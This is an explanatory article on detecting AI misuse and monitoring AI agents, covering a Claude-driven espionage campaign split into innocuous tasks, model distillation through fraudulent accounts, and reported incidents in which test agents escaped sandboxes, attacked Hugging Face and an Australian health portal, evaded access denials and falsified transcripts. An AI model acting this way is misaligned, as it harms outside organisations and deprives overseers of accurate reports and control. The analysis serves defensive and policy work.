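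The operators chose the targets and built a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, to run the attacks. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. One instance might scan a network, while another checked whether a password worked. Security firms do the same things when they test clients' defences, and the operators claimed to work for such firms. Claude could not easily tell a test from a real attack, because the framework held the overall plan and gave each instance only its own job.

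Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's shorter post about the campaign, people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per target, such as approving the move from studying a network to breaking into it. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person then reviewed the result in two to ten minutes. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in the post and corrected it the next day.) Claude also claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

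The estimate of 80% to 90% is less precise than it sounds. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests and did not define a unit of work. The estimate also seems to exclude building the framework, which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the "hardest part of this entire system", according to Lawfare. Klein suggested that one person using the finished framework could do the work of about ten.

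The operators' cover story worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so it's unclear how long detection took. Over the ten days after detection, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers, the programs that sort requests into categories such as harmless and suspicious, and began developing a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

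### The missing technical evidence

Security researchers criticised the report because it contained almost nothing they could check. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses an attacker used or the fingerprints of malicious files. An organisation attacked with the same tools from the same computers can then infer that it was a victim of the same campaign, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Anthropic published no indicators and did not name the attackers' tools.

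The Stack, a technology news site, collected some of the reactions. A security specialist who writes as djnn objected that little of the report's information was verifiable and that it didn't explain how defenders could identify an AI agent in their networks. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. In a BleepingComputer article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the security expert Kevin Beaumont argued that existing detection methods would probably work against the open-source tools involved.

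Lawfare answered part of this criticism by saying that such a group would be expected to use open-source tools. Anthropic also says that it shared information with affected organisations and industry partners, so some of them may have received indicators privately. Private sharing doesn't help a victim that Anthropic failed to identify. The Stack points out that a month earlier the security company Volexity had published indicators with its own report on a suspected China-linked group using language models, so Anthropic had a recent example to follow.

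Outsiders therefore have to take Anthropic's word for who was responsible and how much of the work Claude did. It is easier to believe that a group used Claude in real intrusions, because Volexity and OpenAI reported similar activity around the same time. Anthropic has since reported many more cases. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 of Anthropic's "GTG" labels under the company's September 2026 misuse report.

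### Copying a model through 24,000 accounts

The second case involved model extraction, copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. The training step is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission.

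| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Reasoning, tool use, coding and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning and grading of answers |

Anthropic puts the total at over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 667 per account. An office worker who asks Claude 30 questions a day would reach that number in just over a month of working days. A provider that reviewed only accounts with more than 5,000 exchanges could miss the whole operation, because 3,200 accounts could collect 16 million answers without any exceeding that limit.

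The workload varied between accounts, however. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which implies an average of more than 3,400 exchanges each. Some of those accounts may have looked unusually busy. By contrast, one proxy service that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

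The content of a single request revealed little either. Anthropic's example is a prompt, similar to one a student might write, that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

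### Is copying a model theft?

Anthropic's post calls the copying "illicit" but doesn't use the word "theft". It accuses the companies of using fraudulent accounts, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and evading its ban on commercial access from China. Fortune (2026) describes the accusation more strongly, as one of violating corporate law, and presents the affair as a dispute over where industry-standard practice begins.

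Those who call the copying theft can argue that a competitor uses deception to obtain, at a fraction of the cost, abilities that were expensive to develop. Critics can reply that Anthropic still has its model, that the copiers received answers from a service that sells answers, and that language models themselves were trained on text by millions of people who weren't asked. Anthropic's post includes no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

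Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. It claims that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges doesn't establish this, because it measures how much text the companies collected, not how much their models improved.

A provider can act against model copying without deciding whether it is theft, because using false identities breaks the provider's rules regardless of what the answers are for. Anthropic argues that copying is also a security risk, since a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks, and its new owner may publish it for anyone to run.

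### One request, one account and linked accounts

A provider can look for misuse at three levels.

| Level | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One request | An openly harmful request, such as one for working malware | A harmless-looking part of a larger plan |
| One account over time | Inhuman speed, or a series of jobs that adds up to an intrusion | Work spread thinly over many accounts |
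| Linked accounts | The same narrow prompts from hundreds of accounts, or resale of access | Accounts with no visible connection |

A check on a single request is fast enough to block the answer, but GTG-1002 had designed its requests to pass such checks. Someone reviewing several days of one account's activity could see the user scan a bank's network, search for weaknesses, and then test passwords. A legitimate tester might do the same, so the provider could ask the customer for proof that the bank had agreed. In the copying case, even an account's full history might have shown only a few hundred questions about data analysis.

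Anthropic linked accounts by comparing internet addresses, request metadata (details other than the request's text) and signs of shared infrastructure. In DeepSeek's case, it also found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Other companies sometimes confirmed seeing the same actors on their own services. Anthropic used metadata to connect some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

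Most of these signals can have innocent causes. Everyone in an office may share an internet address, and a popular coding tool may send the same instructions for all its users. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and one signal flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 honest ones, so about 18% of the flagged accounts are fraudulent. If the provider also requires a second, independent signal with the same error rates, 19,440 fraudulent accounts and about 1,000 honest ones remain, and the share rises to 95%. In practice the signals are rarely independent, because an office that shares an internet address may also share a credit card.

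Some coordinated misuse would remain invisible even with good signals. An attacker can send half the tasks to Claude and half to another company's model, so neither provider sees the full sequence. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, which could help if the others do the same.

### How Clio groups conversations

The signals above work best when an analyst already knows what to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had predicted, without having staff read millions of conversations. In research on how people use Claude, it works as follows:

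1. Clio takes a sample of conversations, in one study a million from a single week.
2. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software counts things such as the number of messages.
3. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
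4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the clusters settle.
5. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
6. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description.
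7. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
8. Clio arranges the clusters into broader categories, which analysts can explore on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful subjects, which had 18 topics. The researchers suspect that part of the drop came from the models' tendency to avoid writing or summarising such material. These percentages measure how accurately Clio sorts conversations by subject, not what share of real misuse it finds.

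The best evidence of Clio's value for security comes from a few cases in live use. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and found a network of automated accounts producing spam. Other clusters led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude. Clio could group such requests by meaning even when their wording differed too much for a simple text search to match them.

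This analysis is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. At that rate, analysing all 16 million exchanges in the copying case would have cost about $7,800, even if each had been a separate conversation.

Clio is much weaker against a single attacker. Its designers say it is not useful for finding rare events, such as one case of extreme misuse. Requests from a small group like GTG-1002 might go unnoticed in a large cluster of legitimate security tests. Neither of Anthropic's two reports credits Clio with the discovery.

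The descriptions can also be wrong or alarmist. In August 2026, after renaming the system Anthropic Insights, Anthropic reported that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one. A security team that asks what is suspicious about each conversation therefore needs to allow "nothing" as an answer.

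### What aggregation does and does not protect

Customers tell AI models about illnesses, lawsuits and unannounced products, and many would object to the provider reading their conversations. Anthropic promises that when it uses Clio to study general usage, its employees have no access to the raw conversations. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the originals, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

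But this protection does not apply to security work. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. Such tracing is hard to avoid, because a provider has to identify an account to ban it. A small number of authorised staff can then read conversations the company has flagged. Limits on who may look, why and for how long protect customers, but customers can't easily verify those limits. Anthropic was able to trace accounts to named researchers at DeepSeek, which suggests how much a provider could learn about any customer's staff.

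Some large customers avoid this through zero-retention contracts, under which the provider agrees not to keep their prompts and answers. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio. The provider may still be able to check each request as it arrives, but it can't search last month's conversations for a pattern it discovered today. If a thief used credentials stolen from such a customer, the conversations might survive only in the customer's own logs.

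Even in research, where all the privacy steps apply, aggregation does not fully protect privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations that made Clio reveal the target's illness in a cluster description. The attack succeeded in up to 65% of cases, and the model meant to check for private information was unreliable.

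Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical against the real system. Before publishing data from outside researchers' studies in August 2026, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the cluster descriptions, and they could not. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project by its distinctive phrases, which shows how unrelated users of one tool can look connected. Anthropic assumed that an attacker would work only from published data. It excluded attacks that use planted conversations because each study takes a random sample from a period disclosed only afterwards. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, an attacker who needs 50 planted conversations in the sample must create about 50,000, and the target's conversation still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included.

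Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn a study's details in advance. They add that malicious actors reportedly insert conversations in the millions, which the copying case supports. But planting more conversations would not make the sample more likely to include the target, so the risk to a particular person in one study is probably small. The audit covered only the data released to researchers, so it doesn't show how Anthropic handles conversations in security investigations.

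Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees instead. The best known is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a result. If D and D′ are two sets of conversations that differ only in one person's data, a system M must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of possible results S. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions. For security there is a more basic problem, because a system that hides the effect of any one person also hides a lone attacker. A provider could publish usage statistics under such a guarantee, but it would need a separate system with fewer privacy protections to find GTG-1002.

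### Models that nobody else can watch

All of this analysis depends on requests passing through a provider. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its files, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer then sees no prompts and has no accounts to ban. A company that hosts open-weight models for others could still analyse its customers' traffic, but outsiders cannot do this for a model that an attacker runs privately.

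Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacking campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek to find targets and start attacks without human intervention. DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, so an attacker could run a similar campaign without sending any requests to a provider.

Targets can still detect an attack from their own logs, which may show a scan, a series of failed logins or a large download, whichever model is behind it. If Beaumont is right that existing methods can detect the common tools, the target's security team may notice an attack that no provider could. The team would have a better chance if providers that do find such campaigns published the indicators.

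## Watched coding agents and unnoticed test agents: OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an attack in its logs but did not know which model was behind it. The attackers turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing. Four months earlier, OpenAI had described how it monitored the coding agents its engineers used. That monitoring covered nearly all of the engineers' sessions, but it did not run on the tests that led to the attack.

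### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

The coding agents at OpenAI can access some company systems and read the code behind the company's safeguards, and in some cases could try to alter those safeguards. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the monitor that OpenAI built to review the agents' work. The monitor runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking and reads the full trace of a session, including the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts.

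The monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes after it ends. It gives suspicious sessions a category and a severity level and passes them to staff. Staff don't have to read the other sessions, which gives engineers some privacy. Because it runs after the session, the monitor can't stop an action. If an agent deleted a database in the first minute of a two-hour session, the alert might take almost two and a half hours to arrive. Faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

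Over five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently pursues a hidden aim. The monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly in custom or local setups.

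In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then switched to a permitted approach. The operators of GTG-1002 had split up their attacks similarly, but here the monitor could read all the steps together. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behavior. Rewording them made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

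### What the monitor may have missed

These figures count what the monitor flagged, and OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses. The best available check is against employees' reports. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others that people might have overlooked.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, which the article does not give. If there were 30, the same reasoning as for clean tests would put the upper bound on the monitor's miss rate at about 10%. That bound also assumes that the reported cases resemble the unreported ones, which they probably don't, because employees report what they notice and a monitor is likely to catch the same obvious cases. An agent that hid its actions from the engineer working with it might also hide them from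 the monitor.

The absence of highest-level alerts is similarly hard to interpret. If the monitor catches only one in ten sessions that involve scheming, there is about a 5% chance that it would miss all of 28 such sessions. The monitor performed perfectly when OpenAI tested it on an agent that tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that this test was easier in several respects than real use.

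The small gap in coverage could still matter. If the tens of millions of sessions were 20 million, the unmonitored 0.1% would be 20,000 sessions. Custom setups may also be riskier than average, since the engineers who build them are often doing something unusual. The monitor and the agents come from the same developer, so they may share blind spots.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July, agents left the test environment and reached the internet.

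*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents mainly sought information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets.

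The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to a compromised server, which they take offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
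| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

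The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for several internal services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was monitoring its own production systems. It uses a language model to sort security records, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Staff then used other agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

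Hugging Face could not tell from any of this who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials, and it reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies worked out who was responsible by comparing such details, the kind of indicators that Anthropic left out of its report on GTG-1002.

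### What monitoring covered the tests

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Before July, OpenAI had used them on many training runs for its most advanced models and on "a significant majority" of its internal coding-agent use. (This is vaguer than the coverage of more than 99.9% it claimed in March, and the two may measure different things.) OpenAI's technical report adds that this monitoring had focused on coding rather than research workloads.

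The tests also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. This was partly deliberate, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests would hide what a model can do. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production, it found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had therefore been monitoring its models least closely in a setting where they behaved much worse than they would for customers.

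But conventional security tools did monitor at least some network and account activity in the test environment, and they raised the three alerts in the timeline. After the first, staff traced a suspicious scan to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. After the second, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of a server. They cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed within two days.

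At that point, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, even though another team had seen signs of it in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The technical report supports this conclusion, since two of the three alerts came before the attack, when stopping the tests would probably have prevented it.

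The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, while agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud credential store.

### Would the missing monitor have prevented the attack?

OpenAI believes its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have detected the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This seems plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and called this "arguably unauthorized".

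The claim calls for caution, however, because OpenAI is describing the monitoring it had in August, after it had investigated the incident and used what it learned to improve the monitor's detection of such behaviour. Its earlier monitor for coding agents reviewed a session only after it ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the test agents' runs ended early on 12 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face began. A monitor that waited for those runs to end would have raised the alarm too late to prevent the break-in.

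An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June staff looked at a run that later proved to be part of the problem, and let it continue. A clear quotation from an agent's reasoning might have been more convincing than a record of network scans, though there is no way to know.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues can't answer the question, because OpenAI's response and planned remedies were outside its scope. They did find that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, which is a different risk to monitoring. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained at least one successful falsification, all on a small scale. For example, an agent could run one command while the transcript showed another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a separate record, and that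 would be a good reason to keep such a record where the agent can't change it.

### An Australian government website

After the July attack, OpenAI searched its records for other misbehaviour by its models. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that on 11 August the company found a breach of the Australian government's portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The breach happened on 18 June, during an internal evaluation in which an agent was researching public spending on medicine. When the portal refused some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way around the restrictions.

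The harm appears to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the review found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. TechRadar reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, though the government has not said what they contained.

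OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after discovering it. It emailed a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security weaknesses. The agency that runs the portal notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity authority, on 15 September.

The government had not noticed the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems failed to detect the breach. The portal was an old system, and requests for statistics are normal on such a site. Marles said the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal, so a defender would have had to pick out one harmful visit among several harmless ones.

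### How long the incidents went unnoticed

Incidents at two other companies allow a rough comparison. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations, in incidents going back to April. An incident involving an internal agent at Meta in March lasted about two hours.

| Incident | Start | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, at the victim | 11 July | Hugging Face, between about 13 and 16 July | About 2 to 5 days |
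| Hugging Face attack, at the developer | 11 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, on 11 August, in a review of past activity | 54 days (84 for the government) |
| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | At most 3 to 4 months |
| Meta's internal agent | March | Not given | At most about 2 hours |

The rows are not fully comparable. Anthropic's figure runs to the day of disclosure, and the company must have known earlier. Meta's figure is the length of the incident, so the detection delay can't have been longer. Hugging Face's figure is a range because the company said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the attack's weekend timing slowed the company down.

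OpenAI took nine days to recognise the attack on Hugging Face, but that figure leaves out earlier warning signs. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before the attack, and its security staff had investigated an ExploitGym run two weeks before it. More sensors would not have fixed the earlier part of the delay, because the relevant people already had some of the evidence and either did not share it or did not see its importance.

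OpenAI had kept enough records to find the Medicare breach later, but no one searched them until the Hugging Face attack gave the company a reason to. OpenAI might have found the breach within days if it had run the same search in June. It would then have known, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that a test agent could break into an outside organisation's system.

### When a test can harm someone outside it

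In the July attack, monitoring worked better in production than in testing. Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring, while the company running the test did not know its agents were attacking anyone.

NIST's report covers only deployed systems, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack. A policy of monitoring every model from its release would therefore not have covered this one, even though the model was running code on another company's production servers.

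What a system can reach is a better guide to how closely it needs monitoring. A model that answers mathematics questions in a program that only stores its answers can do little damage, and monitoring every such test closely would waste money. An agent with a shell, a network connection or working credentials can affect other people's systems, whatever its owner calls the environment. For example, a new version of the online shop's assistant might be tested with invented orders but a real email account. A faulty instruction could then cause it to email actual customers, so the shop would need the same records of tool calls as in production.

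Stricter isolation is probably the most effective single measure, and OpenAI's plan relies heavily on it, but it doesn't remove the need for monitoring. The company had already tested and validated the environment that failed, and its agents got out through weaknesses that nobody knew about. Some tests can't be isolated at all. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing research on the internet, so cutting its connection would have ended the test.

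OpenAI had at least one other case besides the July attack and the Medicare breach. On 26 May, agents in a separate training run with approved, filtered internet access found publicly exposed access tokens belonging to six Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence of a connection with the July attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

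### OpenAI's plan to monitor every model with tools

In its technical report, OpenAI set a goal of extending chain-of-thought monitoring to all workloads that connect a model to tools. By 26 August, it had made this monitoring compulsory for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools. For models in the class of Astra, its next major model, the rule also covers any other use with tools.

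The plan also changes what happens after an alert. OpenAI aims for the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also developing tools to shut down a test if no one responds.

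Even this could be too slow for some attacks. On 11 July, Hugging Face's internal credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak. A team that took the full hour would have lost those credentials, though it could have prevented most of what followed over the next two days. An alert about the agents' behaviour before they reached Hugging Face would have left much more time.

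OpenAI also plans to monitor accounts and network traffic consistently across its research systems, and to place decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. These measures don't depend on what an agent writes in its chain of thought, which matters because future models may reason in ways that are harder for a monitor to read.

The technical report doesn't give the share of tool-connected workloads that OpenAI monitors or a date by which it expects to cover the rest. In late August, some research was slowly resuming under the new rules, while other work was waiting for upgrades. The compulsory part also excludes models less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. These models may be less likely to break into another company's systems, but one with a working password could still do damage. OpenAI couldn't count on noticing until it met its broader goal.

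## A legal duty to monitor after release: the EU AI Act

OpenAI set its own rules for monitoring agents and can change them. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, will require monitoring of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The online shop's assistant would probably not be classed as high-risk. The requirement would probably not apply to OpenAI's test agents either, because the Act mostly excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market.

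The Act gives most of the duties to the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. It gives fewer to the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work.

### What the provider must do

The European Commission's *Article 72*, the current official text of the monitoring duty, requires a provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. The data may come from deployers or other sources, but must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, but Article 72 doesn't specify how many outputs to check or how quickly to notice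 a problem.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and these logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article lists particular fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The provider of a recruitment system could record each applicant's score but not the text the model read, and no one could then use the log to find an instruction hidden in that text.

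Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. As Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows, the duty covers only logs "under their control". If the system runs on the customer's own servers, the provider may have no logs to keep.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* normally gives a provider 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report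 first.

The reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a system starts rejecting applicants unlawfully on 3 March, and the provider notices on 20 April and reports it on 5 May. The authority learns of the harm after 63 days, but the provider has still met the deadline. Article 73 therefore limits the delay in reporting but not in detection. A provider that never notices an incident can't miss the deadline, although it may well have violated Article 72.

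After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. A security team that wants to patch a flaw within the hour should therefore preserve the old version and notify the authorities first.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it operates. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authority. The deployer, like the provider, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article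 26*, an employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

Six months is a short time to keep logs when an attack is designed to stay hidden. If a company discovers in October that someone poisoned its system in February, the relevant logs may already be gone. A deployer can keep logs longer if data protection law allows it.

Many deployers seem unaware of these duties. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who helps them prepare says a common misconception is that compliance is "the vendor's job".

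### Must a provider look for attacks?

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*, it calls, "where appropriate", for measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), inputs designed to make a model err, and confidentiality attacks. Instructions hidden in a document probably count as inputs designed to make a model err. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives model theft as an example of a confidentiality attack.

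Article 72 doesn't mention attacks, but it requires a provider to evaluate continuous compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. A provider probably can't know that its defences against poisoning still work without ever looking for signs of poisoning in live use.

A provider could argue that Article 15 governs how it designs the system, so it complies by building in a detector and occasionally checking that the detector runs. The words "where appropriate" and "proportionate" would support this argument. The Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, also restates an existing rule that a high-risk system meeting certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

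Article 72 probably requires providers to do some searching for attacks where attacks are a realistic threat. It doesn't require a team to watch for them around the clock, and a provider that reviewed its data once a quarter might comply.

### A recruitment system under attack

Suppose an employer buys a system that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The vendor built it on a language model rented from another company. Some applicants then add white text on a white background to their CVs, telling the model to rank them first.

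| | Employer (deployer) | Vendor (provider) | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it holds | CVs, rankings and hiring decisions | Model instructions, software versions and, if it hosts the system, logs | Requests to the model, perhaps for a limited time |
| What it could notice | Top-ranked applicants who clearly don't fit the job | The same hidden sentence in CVs sent to many employers | Many similar injection attempts |
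| Main duty | Monitor use and inform the vendor | Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Supply the information and help agreed with the vendor |

The vendor has the main duty to look for the attack and may be the only one able to see it across several employers. But it doesn't know who got the job or how the interviews went. Article 72 lets the vendor use data from deployers but doesn't specify what they must hand over, so the contract between the vendor and the employer should list the records the employer will share. The Act does require a written agreement between the vendor and the model developer.

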